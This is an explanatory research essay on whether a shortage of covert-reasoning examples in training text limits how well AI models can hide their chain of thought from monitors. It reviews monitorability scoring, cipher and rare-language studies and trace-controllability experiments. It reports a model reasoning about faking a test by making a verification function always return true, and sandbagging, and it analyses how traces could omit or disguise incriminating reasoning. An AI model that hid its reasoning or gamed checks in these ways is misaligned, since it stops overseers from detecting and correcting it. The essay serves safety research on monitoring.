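# Does a shortage of examples of hidden reasoning in training text limit how well AI models can hide their reasoning?

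## Reasoning traces, monitors and the scarcity hypothesis

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. These steps are its reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT). Most traces are in ordinary language, so a second system, called a monitor, can read them and look for signs that the model is, for example, cheating on a test or planning to ignore an instruction. The monitor is usually another language model. Monitoring works only if these signs appear in the trace, so a model that could leave them out and still solve the problem could largely evade the monitor.

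Models have so far seemed bad at hiding their reasoning. One proposed reason, the scarcity hypothesis, is that their training text contains very few examples of anyone doing it. If it is right, the protection lasts about as long as such examples stay rare. The question has some urgency because tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, show monitoring getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

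### Where a reasoning trace comes from

Developers build a reasoning model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large amount of text, most of it written by people. It picks up grammar, facts and the ways people set out arguments in writing. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example texts, which for a reasoning model include long worked solutions. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) describes training on these solutions as a common "cold start" for the stage that follows.

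Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the outputs that earned reward more likely. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments on two small models, the reward covered the accuracy and format of the answer, but not whether the reasoning was honest or complete.

RL on outcomes therefore shapes the trace indirectly. OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* describes the process as a search for traces that raise the chance of a rewarded answer. It argues that because the model learned from human text, the most useful traces will probably be in human language and to the point, and that RL will then reinforce them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from the main AI companies and several institutes, compares the trace to a model's activations, the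 numbers that pass between its internal layers, because training supervises neither directly. The trace is worth reading because, like the activations, it may contain information that would lose reward if it appeared in the final answer, such as an intent to misbehave.

### What a monitor can get from an incomplete trace

A monitor reads the trace, often along with the model's actions and final answer, and flags anything that looks suspicious. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or pass the case to a person. *CoT Monitoring* describes a real training run in which a model working on a coding task wrote in its trace that it could "fudge" the work by making a verification function always return true. A monitor built on GPT-4o, an older model, caught it.

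The final answer would often be a poor substitute for the reasoning trace. *Value Leakage* (2026) studies how a model's own values tilt its answers. In one of its tests, monitors that saw only the response to the user did much worse than monitors that read the trace, for every model in the test.

A trace is still not a full record of how the model reached its answer. The AI developer Anthropic asked in 2025 whether anyone could trust what models write there. The worry is fair, but a monitor can work from an incomplete record. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2×2=4. A monitor that can also compute 2×2 can follow the trace despite the missing step.

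A reasoning trace is useful to a monitor if it contains the relevant information and the monitor can understand it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls these two properties coverage and legibility. A trace is obfuscated if it leaves out or disguises the reasoning behind what the model does, whether or not this is deliberate. A model that skips a step because it doesn't need to write it down leaves the same gap as one that skips it to avoid detection.

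Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why the relevant reasoning might appear in a trace, and much of the argument about scarcity depends on the difference between them. The first is that the model sometimes *needs* to write its reasoning down. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer architecture, in which information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a word. Information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through a written word that the model then reads. The trace therefore serves as working memory, and a long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through it. The second reason is that the model may *tend* to think out loud even when it doesn't need to.

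The tendency is the weaker protection because a model that becomes aware of a monitor could override it, as could a training rule that penalises long traces. The need makes a model write out some of its reasoning, but not necessarily the incriminating part, and nothing in the architecture forces words to carry their usual meanings. Korbak and colleagues also concede that it was unclear how much of monitoring's success up to 2025 came from the need and how much from the tendency.

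A model's capability, or what it can do when asked or pushed, is also distinct from its propensity, or what it tends to do unprompted. The scarcity hypothesis is about capability, so finding a model that often tries to hide its reasoning but fails would not refute it.

### Scoring monitorability

Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing. The evidence can go beyond the trace: UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes actions and outputs. The score that researchers use most often in this literature is g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates, which is simply their product:

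g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags. The true-negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it clears, or one minus the false-positive rate. A monitor that catches 72% of bad cases and clears 95% of innocent ones scores 0.72 × 0.95 = 0.684. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but scores zero, and one that decides by coin flip scores 0.25.

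A monitor's detection rate can mislead on its own because it doesn't account for false alarms. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared nudges that reached a model implicitly with nudges stated outright. In one setting, stating the nudge outright raised the monitor's detection rate by 11 points. But g-mean², which also accounts for false alarms, rose only from 0.486 to 0.496, because the monitor also wrongly flagged more of the cases in which the nudge had changed nothing.

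The score also doesn't reflect how common bad cases are. If 100 runs in 100,000 are bad, the monitor with a score of 0.684 catches 72 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much trouble an alarm causes. Korbak and colleagues point out that a high false-positive rate may be acceptable where the developer can easily have the model try again.

Computing recall requires knowing which cases are bad, and often nobody does. Many tests ask a model the same question with and without a hint toward a particular answer, and the monitor must judge from the trace whether the hint swayed the model. Nobody can tell for any single response whether the model would have given that answer anyway. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets out the standard workaround, which uses rates. If the model gives the hinted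 answer 20% of the time without the hint and 60% of the time with it, the hint accounts for at least 40 of every 60 hinted answers, or two-thirds, and a good monitor should flag at least that share. A monitor that flags 48% of the hinted answers has an adjusted true-positive rate of 0.48 ÷ 0.667 = 0.72 (the method caps this rate at 1). The true-negative part is the geometric mean of two rates, one for responses without the hint and one for responses in which the model saw the hint but did not give the hinted answer. If both are 95%, the score is again 0.72 × 0.95 = 0.684.

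This calculation is meaningless when the hint has no effect, and with few samples a hint with no effect can appear to have one. Guan and colleagues found that this had distorted their own earlier results. In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can, monitorability had seemed to drop late in an RL run. But many of the wrong answers that the monitor had supposedly missed were ordinary mistakes, and after about step 600 too few valid cases remained to report a score. A falling g-mean² therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has begun to obfuscate.

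### The scarcity hypothesis

A concealment demonstration is a training text that shows covert reasoning as someone carries it out, as opposed to a text that describes it. A novel about an embezzler who keeps a scheme off the books describes concealment. A demonstration would be more like the embezzler's own working notes, if they helped to work out the scheme and yet looked harmless to an auditor. The scarcity hypothesis can then be put as a chain of three claims and a conclusion:

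1. People rarely write down covert reasoning as they do it, so training text contains few concealment demonstrations.
2. Models learn poorly the skills that are rare in their training text.
3. RL mostly strengthens what a model already does some of the time.

Conclusion: models hide their reasoning badly, and RL on its own will not soon change that.

It is plausible that human writing contains few examples of hidden reasoning, because people can keep a secret plan in their heads and have little reason to write it down in disguise. When they do, the surviving text shows only the innocent cover and not the reasoning beneath it, so a model can learn little from it about hiding reasoning. But models now write some of the training text, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that data written by models can increase their control over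 their reasoning traces.

Some evidence from RL supports the claim about rare skills. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which rarer tasks needed more training data before performance improved. It remains unclear how rare a skill must be before RL struggles to improve it, and whether a model could learn to hide its reasoning by combining more common skills, such as summarising, writing in character or leaving things out.

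The claim about RL rests on the fact that training can reinforce only outputs the model has produced. If a model successfully hides its reasoning once in a million attempts, then 100,000 attempts give it about a 10% chance of producing even one success to learn from. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the same run would yield about a hundred successes. Xiong and colleagues provide indirect evidence that RL works by narrowing the range of a model's responses. They attribute the early gains in monitorability they saw mainly to the models settling into a smaller set of more predictable responses.

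One objection to this part of the chain predates reasoning models. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023) argued that models trained on their own outputs can learn behaviour that is uncommon in human text if it earns reward, much as AlphaGo, the Go program, came to play better than the people whose games it had learned from. The comparison is good up to a point, but AlphaGo could improve in small steps because a slightly better player wins slightly more games, whereas the arithmetic above assumes that hiding either succeeds or fails. If a half-hidden plan also earns slightly more reward than an open one, RL can improve hiding gradually, and the rarity of full successes matters much less.

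### Four other explanations

The observation to be explained mostly concerns controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the content or form of its reasoning trace. Researchers use it as a stand-in for the ability to hide reasoning, which is hard to elicit directly. Models follow such instructions far less often than they follow the same kind of instruction about their final answers. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) calls the reason for this gap an important open question. Scarcity is one of at least five possible explanations.

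Models may need to write out intermediate steps to solve hard tasks, as Korbak and colleagues describe. This need would limit how well a model could hide its reasoning, however many examples of hidden reasoning it had read. The limit moves to harder tasks as models get better at solving problems without writing out the steps. This need is a poor explanation for failures on easy questions, or for a model's failure to end its trace with a set phrase, which takes up hardly any working memory.

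Another possibility is that training never rewarded models for controlling their reasoning traces. Outcome-based RL rewards correct answers and doesn't penalize a model for ignoring an instruction about its reasoning. Models could therefore have this ability without using it. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) interprets the effect of a little fine-tuning on controllability as bringing out something latent.

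Alternatively, the form of reasoning traces may have become habitual. If RL narrows a model's responses, it may also fix how the model begins to reason, so that an instruction to reason differently has no effect. Van Deventer and colleagues link low control over reasoning to traces whose openings hardly vary.

Finally, models may have no incentive to hide their reasoning if nobody penalises what their traces reveal. This is a plausible account of whether models tend to hide their reasoning, but it explains less well why they fail controllability tests, which explicitly instruct them to change their traces. However, Nishimura-Gasparian notes that a model with reasons of its own might control its trace in ways that no instruction brings out, in which case the tests understate its ability.

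These explanations can all be partly true at once. They do, however, predict different things when someone changes the training or the task.

| Explanation | Developers add concealment demonstrations | Tasks get harder | RL rewards hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Hiding improves, and more than after the same amount of other text | Little change; hiding is poor on easy tasks too | Little progress until the model has seen demonstrations |
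| Necessity | Hiding improves on easy tasks; on hard ones the steps stay, perhaps in disguise | Hiding gets worse or costs accuracy | Hiding spreads on easy tasks and costs accuracy on hard ones |
| Control never rewarded | Hiding improves, but practice at any kind of trace control helps about as much | Little change | Fast progress |
| Habit | Hiding improves if the new text breaks the usual form of the trace | Little change | A slow start, then fast progress once the form varies |
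| No motive | Little change in unprompted behaviour | Little change | Fast progress, since the reward supplies the motive |

If a model hides its reasoning better after training on added demonstrations of hidden reasoning, that is weak evidence for the scarcity hypothesis by itself, because most of the other explanations also allow for an improvement. A better test would compare this model with a second one trained on the same number of examples of trace control that involve no concealment. If the second model improves as much, a shortage of demonstrations of hidden reasoning was not what limited it.

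RL results are similarly ambiguous, because either scarce examples or habit could explain a slow start. A researcher can distinguish the two by changing only how the trace begins. If habit was the obstacle, the model should gain control at once, but if it never learned the skill, it should keep failing.

Few researchers can repeat the pretraining of a leading model with new text mixed in. Many instead study a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to display a suspected failure. A model organism that hides its reasoning well shows that training can produce the skill, but not how likely ordinary training is to produce it. That likelihood depends on how much of the deliberate training had to be about hiding.

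## How the frequency of a skill in training text affects a model's ability

The scarcity hypothesis depends on the claim that models do badly at skills that rarely appear in their training text. Tests on ciphers and programming languages support this claim for older models, and for newer ones that have to answer in one attempt. The support is much weaker when a model can try something, see what went wrong and try again.

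### Common and rare ciphers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that learning to predict the next word of internet text would affect models' performance even on tasks with a single correct answer, where the answer's likelihood as text shouldn't matter. They expected models to do better at common tasks than at equally complex rare ones, and better when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words. They expected the likelihood of the input to matter too, but less.

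One of their tasks was the shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, probably because people on forums have long used it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. The two are equally hard to undo. But when GPT-4 had to recover the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it succeeded with a shift of 13 and produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" with a shift of 12. The wrong answer is good English and has the right number of words, but it has little else in common with the original.

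GPT-4 was also much better at decoding messages when the plain text was a likely sequence of words. It decoded 51% of these messages correctly, but only 13% when the plain text was an unlikely sequence. GPT-4 also did better on the more common version of a task that didn't involve ciphers. It translated 42% of sentences correctly into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but only 23% into a rare form.

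For hidden reasoning, the two effects could partly offset each other. Reasoning covertly is a rare task, which would make it harder for a model, but a trace that reads like an ordinary, innocent solution is likely text, which would make it easier. A trace in strange notation would be harder to produce because the task is rare and the text is unlikely.

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The gap between common and rare versions of a task almost vanished, but it returned when the tasks were made harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was much better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. Even on the tasks that were not made harder, o1 still did better when the correct answer was more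 likely. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

On some rare tasks, o1 matched its usual accuracy only by reasoning for longer. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but the second task took far more tokens (the words and word fragments that models write in). A model might also reason for longer to make up for having seen few examples of concealment, but a monitor could then read the extra steps in the trace.

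### Rare programming languages

Programming languages allow a cleaner test because the same problem can be set in different languages. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave models 80 short programming problems to solve in five esoteric languages, which people invented as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck has eight commands, a Whitespace program consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program reads like a play. Public code in these languages is very rare. On the code-sharing site GitHub, Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 projects tagged as Python and 11 tagged as Shakespeare.

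The best models solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in the esoteric languages, and the solved problems were all in the easiest quarter. The abstract of the version for ICLR, a machine learning conference, makes a looser comparison between the models' scores of 85–95% on standard coding tests and 0–11% on *EsoLang-Bench*.

Sharma and Chopra then tested ways to raise the models' scores. Adding three solved programs to the prompt raised the average score by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.505). Feedback from an interpreter, the program that runs the code, helped more. GPT-5.4's score in Befunge-98, a language whose code is laid out on a two-dimensional grid, rose from 2.5% to 11.2% when the model had up to five attempts and a report of what went wrong after each. Adding written criticism from a second model did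 not raise scores further.

These scores were soon out of date. In June, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested coding agents on the same problems in four of the languages. The agents could edit files, run their programs any number of times and reuse earlier work on later problems. Each had three chances per problem to pass the hidden tests. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 86.9% and the weakest agent, Kimi K2.5, 11.3%. The table shows GPT-5.4's results from both studies.

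| Language | GitHub projects | One answer | Up to five attempts with feedback | Working as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | 1.2% | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

With better tools and more time, GPT-5.4 went from solving no Whitespace problems to solving all of them, without further training on Whitespace. The shortage of examples had limited only what the model could write in a few attempts.

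The rarity of each language also doesn't predict the results well. All six agents did better in Whitespace than in Brainfuck, although Brainfuck has about 16 times as many GitHub projects. Sharma and Chopra see a pattern in the errors, with most programs in the rarest languages failing before they start and those in the less rare ones usually running but doing the wrong thing. But they place Befunge-98 in the less rare group and Whitespace in the rarest, even though Befunge-98 has fewer projects by their own count. Among rare languages, design seems to matter at least as much as how much of the language a model has seen.

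Sharma and Chopra still think that rarity explains most of the gap between esoteric and ordinary languages. They argue that models can solve much harder problems, including olympiad mathematics, when the problems take a familiar form. This argument is reasonable, but they concede that only a controlled experiment could settle the question, such as one that trains models on different amounts of an invented language.

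The strongest agents often avoided writing the rare language directly. On one Brainfuck problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote a program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated a Brainfuck program 13 times as long, which passed. When Sharma and colleagues banned this approach, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, which compares agents in the more common languages Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, found that agents also drafted in Python to avoid unfamiliar languages, in which they repeatedly wrote programs that would not compile. Rarity therefore still reduces a model's ability when it has to write directly in the rare language, and much of the agents' success came from avoiding this.

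### Centuries-old ciphers

In the autumn of 2026, people used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. The engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a coded 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). It took six hours, and Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking. The model had to work from one blurry scan of a 1969 reproduction, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), so it also did the transcription, normally a different specialist's job. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had solved most of them since mid-September.

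GPT-4 had trouble with a shift of 12 only three years earlier. Models have improved a great deal since, but the task is also different. A codebreaker can propose a key, apply it, and try another if the result isn't French. Church told AFP that AI mostly brings "persistence". In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) similarly said that AI is good at tasks that involve a lot of searching and testing. He was discussing another reported solution, which readers of the post questioned.

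These successes don't show how often AI solves ciphers, since people mostly publicise the ones they solve. Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026) don't show this either, because they found that ChatGPT could solve simple ciphers on old postcards but chose typical examples to show it. Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help AI with them. If that includes a lack of related texts, rarity still matters even for the strongest models.

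### Reading, writing and reasoning in an encoding

All of these codebreaking results are about reading an encoding. A model may be worse at writing in that encoding, and worse still at reasoning in it.

When a model decodes a message, the output is ordinary language, so its knowledge of what people usually write helps it at every word. That knowledge is much less useful for encoding, where the correct output is a string of letters that looks like nonsense. GPT-4's results fit this explanation. With the shift of 13, it was correct on 51% of likely sentences when decoding, but on only 21% of likely sentences and 11% of unlikely ones when encoding.

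Reasoning in an encoding is harder still because each step must be correct, encoded, and clear enough for the model to build the next step on it. An error can spoil all the reasoning that follows, whereas an error in an encoded message spoils only a word or two. Neither the cipher solutions nor the programming tests required the model to build on its own encoded text.

The agents' results in Brainfuck are perhaps the nearest comparison. Sharma and colleagues explain that writing Brainfuck by hand means keeping track of many positions and values that have no names in the code, whereas they do have names in a Python program that generates the Brainfuck. The agents reasoned in a familiar language and used a program to do the conversion. A model that needed to hide its reasoning could not use this method in its trace, because the monitor could read the familiar version.

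None of this applies to a model that hides reasoning steps by leaving them out, if it can solve the problem without writing them down.

### What human text contains

McCoy and colleagues' ratio of 100 to one compares two ciphers, and Sharma and Chopra counted code projects. Neither figure measures how often people write out covert reasoning, so the claim that examples of it are rare has to rest on general knowledge of the kinds of text people produce.

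Fiction is full of characters who think one thing and say another, such as a narrator who plans a murder and then chats pleasantly with the victim. These characters hide their thoughts in dialogue, but the reader sees those thoughts written out in plain words. A reasoning model that copied this pattern would plan openly in its trace and then give an innocent answer, which a monitor reading the trace can catch. Novels may therefore teach models a good deal about deceiving people in conversation but very little about hiding a plan from someone who reads their reasoning.

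Trial records, spies' memoirs and histories of fraud have a similar limitation. They describe what people hid, but usually afterwards and in plain language. Coded speech is closer to hidden reasoning, since a euphemism or a letter written to get past a censor carries its second meaning in the words themselves. But most examples are short and tend to pass on a conclusion the writer had already reached. Books about secret writing contain worked examples, but these are also mostly of finished messages.

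Some private notes were written in disguised form. Samuel Pepys kept a diary in shorthand in the 1660s, and it includes plenty that he would not have wanted others to read. But almost everyone now reads it in transcription, so a model has probably learned far more from the plain version than from the shorthand.

Training text contains many accounts that omit part of the reasoning behind them. A published proof leaves out the false starts, and a press release leaves out the argument that came before it. The omitted material seldom appears in the training text, but the finished accounts are common. It is therefore more plausible that a shortage of examples limits models' ability to disguise their reasoning than their ability to leave out the awkward parts. Reasoning traces written by models and text about monitoring, which are newly added to training data, may also make examples of both disguise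 and omission more common.

### Building a skill from common parts

A model doesn't need to have seen a whole task to do it. The model couldn't have read a solution to the 1809 letter, because none existed, but it had presumably read a lot of French, accounts of how people break ciphers, and code for testing guesses. Hidden reasoning might likewise draw on more ordinary skills.

Suppose a task needs four skills at once and a model manages each 20% of the time. If the four are independent, the model succeeds at the task 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the time. That is often enough to give RL successes to reinforce, even though it looks like failure.

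A model is less likely to keep its reasoning hidden throughout a long trace. If it reveals its reasoning in 1% of sentences, it will get through a 200-sentence trace without a slip only 13% of the time. If it reveals its reasoning in 0.1% of sentences, it will succeed 82% of the time. Long traces therefore protect well against a model that is only decent at hiding its reasoning, but that protection could disappear quickly once the model improves.

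There is also evidence that models combine skills less freely than this suggests. Sharma and Chopra cite a test in which models judged whether mathematical functions, built up in layers from simpler ones, were convex. The models' score, out of a maximum of 1, fell from almost 1 with two layers to about 0.2 with 100, even though each added layer was the same kind of step.

In their study of coding agents, Sharma and colleagues tested more directly what a model needs to combine skills. They gave three weaker agents a written description of the strongest agents' method, then added a small library of working Python code for carrying it out, but no solved problems. The description barely helped, but the library greatly helped two of the three. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems each agent solved.

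| Agent | No help | Description | Description and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Two of the agents could combine the parts once they had them, but the weakest could not. If training text works the same way, descriptions of concealment should add little to a model's ability, while practice at the component skills could add a lot, even if none of it involved hiding anything. That assumption is very uncertain, because the agents got this help in their prompts and their training didn't change. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also had models learn unfamiliar programming languages while working on a task, instead of training them on more examples.

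The agents and the codebreakers got feedback on their mistakes, which a model hiding its reasoning would usually lack. An interpreter reports an agent's error at once, and a codebreaker's wrong key produces gibberish. A monitor that only sends its alarms to the developer gives the model nothing to learn from. The model could try to judge its own trace while writing it, but any checking it wrote down would be part of that trace, where the monitor could see it.

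## Why models struggle to control their reasoning traces

Most of the evidence that models are bad at hiding their reasoning comes from tests in which they have no reason to hide it. A researcher gives the model an ordinary question and a harmless instruction about its reasoning trace, such as to write in capitals, number each sentence or avoid a certain word. The model usually fails to follow the instruction in its trace, but it follows the same instruction much more often in its answer. Human text is full of capitals and numbered sentences, so a shortage of examples doesn't obviously explain the failure.

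### Harmless instructions as a stand-in

It is hard to test directly how well a model hides its reasoning. When the model succeeds, its trace looks innocent, so a researcher can't count the successes without already knowing how the model reached its answers. A model asked to hide something may also refuse, and the result depends on the monitor's skill as well as the model's. Researchers can instead give the model a harmless instruction about its trace, and a simple program can usually check whether the trace complies.

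Nishimura-Gasparian points out that a model with good control of its trace could hide its reasoning by leaving out incriminating information or adding an innocent reason for doing something suspicious. Avoiding a word and inserting a required sentence are small versions of these two tactics. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also links control to hiding, listing controllability next to monitor evasion under "adversarial conditions".

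However, the resemblance is loose. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian's examples, a small open model had to answer a question about Heisenberg's uncertainty principle without using the word "uncertainty" in its trace. It succeeded by not naming the principle, but a monitor could presumably still follow the physics. A model can also fail such a test for reasons that would not stop it from hiding its reasoning.

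### The same instructions in traces and answers

In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on 300 prompts, each pairing a question with an instruction. The questions ranged from primary-school arithmetic to competition mathematics and graduate-level science. There were six kinds of instruction: use a particular language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write in JSON (a format for structured data), use only capitals, and use no commas. They chose open models because the developers of the leading closed models did not give outsiders access to the traces.

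Each model received the pairs in two versions. In one, the instruction applied to the reasoning trace. In the other, the model had to set out its reasoning in the answer, and the instruction applied there. On average, the models complied in 15.6% of traces and 57.3% of answers. Qwen3-235B had the highest compliance rate in answers, at 78.7%, but complied in only 25.0% of its traces.

Even the 15.6% figure partly reflects luck. All six models scored over 27% on the language instructions, but 14 of those 52 instructions asked for English, so a model that always reasoned in English would have scored about 27%. The word limits were also loose enough that GPT-OSS-120B met them about a fifth of the time without being given any instruction. On capitals and JSON, where luck doesn't help, every model scored zero in its traces. The one clear success was DeepSeek-R1, which used the right language every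 time.

The models can write out reasoning in these forms in their answers. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, produced JSON in 75% of its answers. But comparing answers with traces isn't entirely fair, because by the time a reasoning model writes its answer, it has already solved the problem in its trace and only has to restate the solution. In the trace, it must solve the problem and follow the instruction at the same time.

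The need to write out intermediate steps seems to explain little of the gap between how often models follow instructions in their traces and in their answers. If it explained the gap, the gap should be widest on hard questions, where the model most needs its trace as working memory. For Qwen3-235B, the gap was 69.8 percentage points on primary-school arithmetic but 26.2 on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. All six models did follow instructions in their traces less often on harder questions, even after Kwon and colleagues adjusted for trace length. But Qwen3-235B's compliance in answers must have fallen even further, since the gap narrowed.

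When a trace broke the instruction, Kwon and colleagues told the model so and asked it to try again. Average compliance rose by about 17 points, but no model reached 45%. Some of the improvement came from second traces being shorter, which made the word limit easier to meet. The coding agents improved much more in rare programming languages, but they could test their programs as often as they liked, while the models here had one retry.

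### The habitual "Okay"

Van Deventer and colleagues tested eight instructions for reasoning traces, mostly on common-sense and school science questions that need little working memory. Four of the instructions, such as writing in capitals, apply from the start of the trace. Of the traces that failed these four, 98–99% broke the rule in their first token.

The researchers then measured the probability that two open models assigned to each possible first token of the trace. With no instruction about the trace, Qwen3-32B gave "Okay" a probability of 99.89%, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think gave it 99.52%. Nearly all the rest went to "Alright". With an instruction, the probability of "Okay" was still 99.40% for Qwen and 98.48% for OLMo.

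The instructions made compliant openings more likely for both models on all four tasks, but the combined probability of all such openings stayed below 0.25% on average, far too low to change what the models wrote. Nishimura-Gasparian gives a similar example in which GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its trace that it should reason in French but failed to do so.

These probabilities suggest that *ReasonIF*'s zeros may mean "rarely" rather than "never". Kwon and colleagues used a common setting that samples only from the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 50%. If "Okay" alone has 99%, the model can't begin with anything else. Nobody has shown that all six models in *ReasonIF* have such fixed openings, but if they do, this setting would have hidden any occasional success.

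To test whether the opening was the obstacle, Van Deventer and colleagues blocked "Okay" and "Alright" as the first token and let the model choose another. They did no further training. Average compliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.078 to 0.254 in Qwen and from 0.029 to 0.225 in OLMo. The table shows the results for each instruction.

| Instruction | Type | Qwen | Qwen, usual openings blocked | OLMo | OLMo, usual openings blocked |
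|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start each sentence with a marker | Add | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Number each sentence | Add | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| End each sentence with a marker | Add | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Use only capitals | Restyle | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Replace some letters with digits | Restyle | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Write in Spanish | Restyle | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
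| Avoid a given word | Suppress | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Avoid the first person | Suppress | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Blocking two words can't teach a model Spanish, so OLMo must already have been able to reason in Spanish, at least on easy questions. Its habit of starting with "Okay" kept it from doing so. The habit explanation predicts this result.

Habit is only part of the explanation, though. Average compliance was still only about a quarter of the maximum, and the models almost never numbered their sentences. When the researchers supplied the first compliant token, numbering improved to 0.79 in Qwen and 0.57 in OLMo. This is weaker evidence of control, because a model whose trace starts with "1." is likely to continue with "2." even without the instruction. Still, the models complied more when given both the instruction and the supplied token than when given the token alone.

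GLM-5.2, a much larger model, had more varied openings and better control over its reasoning traces. Its most common opening, "The question", began 77.7% of traces without an instruction and 30.0% with one. Its average compliance was about 0.5. These results fit the habit explanation, but GLM-5.2 differs from the other two models in many other ways.

The finding makes low controllability scores less reassuring. Van Deventer and colleagues point out that a model can mislead a monitor without changing how its trace opens. A trace can start with "Okay" and still omit the real reason for a decision. If a model fails a test because of its first word, the result may understate how well it can control the rest of the trace.

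### Leaving things out

Van Deventer and colleagues conclude that changing the opening mainly helps models add or restyle text, and that suppressing text is a different kind of task. Their results for blocked openings only partly fit this conclusion. Restyling improved most, but Qwen got much better at avoiding the first person and barely better at numbering sentences. Blocking "Okay" may have steered Qwen away from its usual chatty style, which uses "I" often.

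When researchers supplied the first 64 tokens of a compliant trace, Qwen scored at least 0.86 on every instruction to add or restyle text, but only 0.32 on avoiding a given word, up from 0.25 when it wrote its own opening. OLMo's word-avoidance score fell from 0.07 to 0.05 with the supplied opening. A good start doesn't help much with word avoidance because the forbidden word can appear anywhere in the trace.

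The researchers also compared twelve models to see whether those that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the models rank in the same order on both tasks and −1 when the order is reversed. Among the six tasks that involve adding or restyling text, every correlation was positive, with a mean of 0.61. The two suppression tasks had a correlation of 0.74 with each other. But correlations between a task in one group and a task in the other ranged from −0.66 to 0.05, with a mean of −0.29. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.82 on using capitals and 0.00 on avoiding a word.

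Part of this split may come from the scoring. A trace that is half in Spanish gets about half marks, but a single use of the forbidden word scores zero, which penalises models that write long traces. Some models may also fail because they discuss the instruction in their traces, which Nishimura-Gasparian found the Qwen3.5 and Kimi models did very often. Naming the word to avoid counts as using it. Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi-K2-Thinking both scored 0.00 on word avoidance in the comparison of twelve models. Similarly, a model that planned its concealment in its trace would reveal that it was hiding something.

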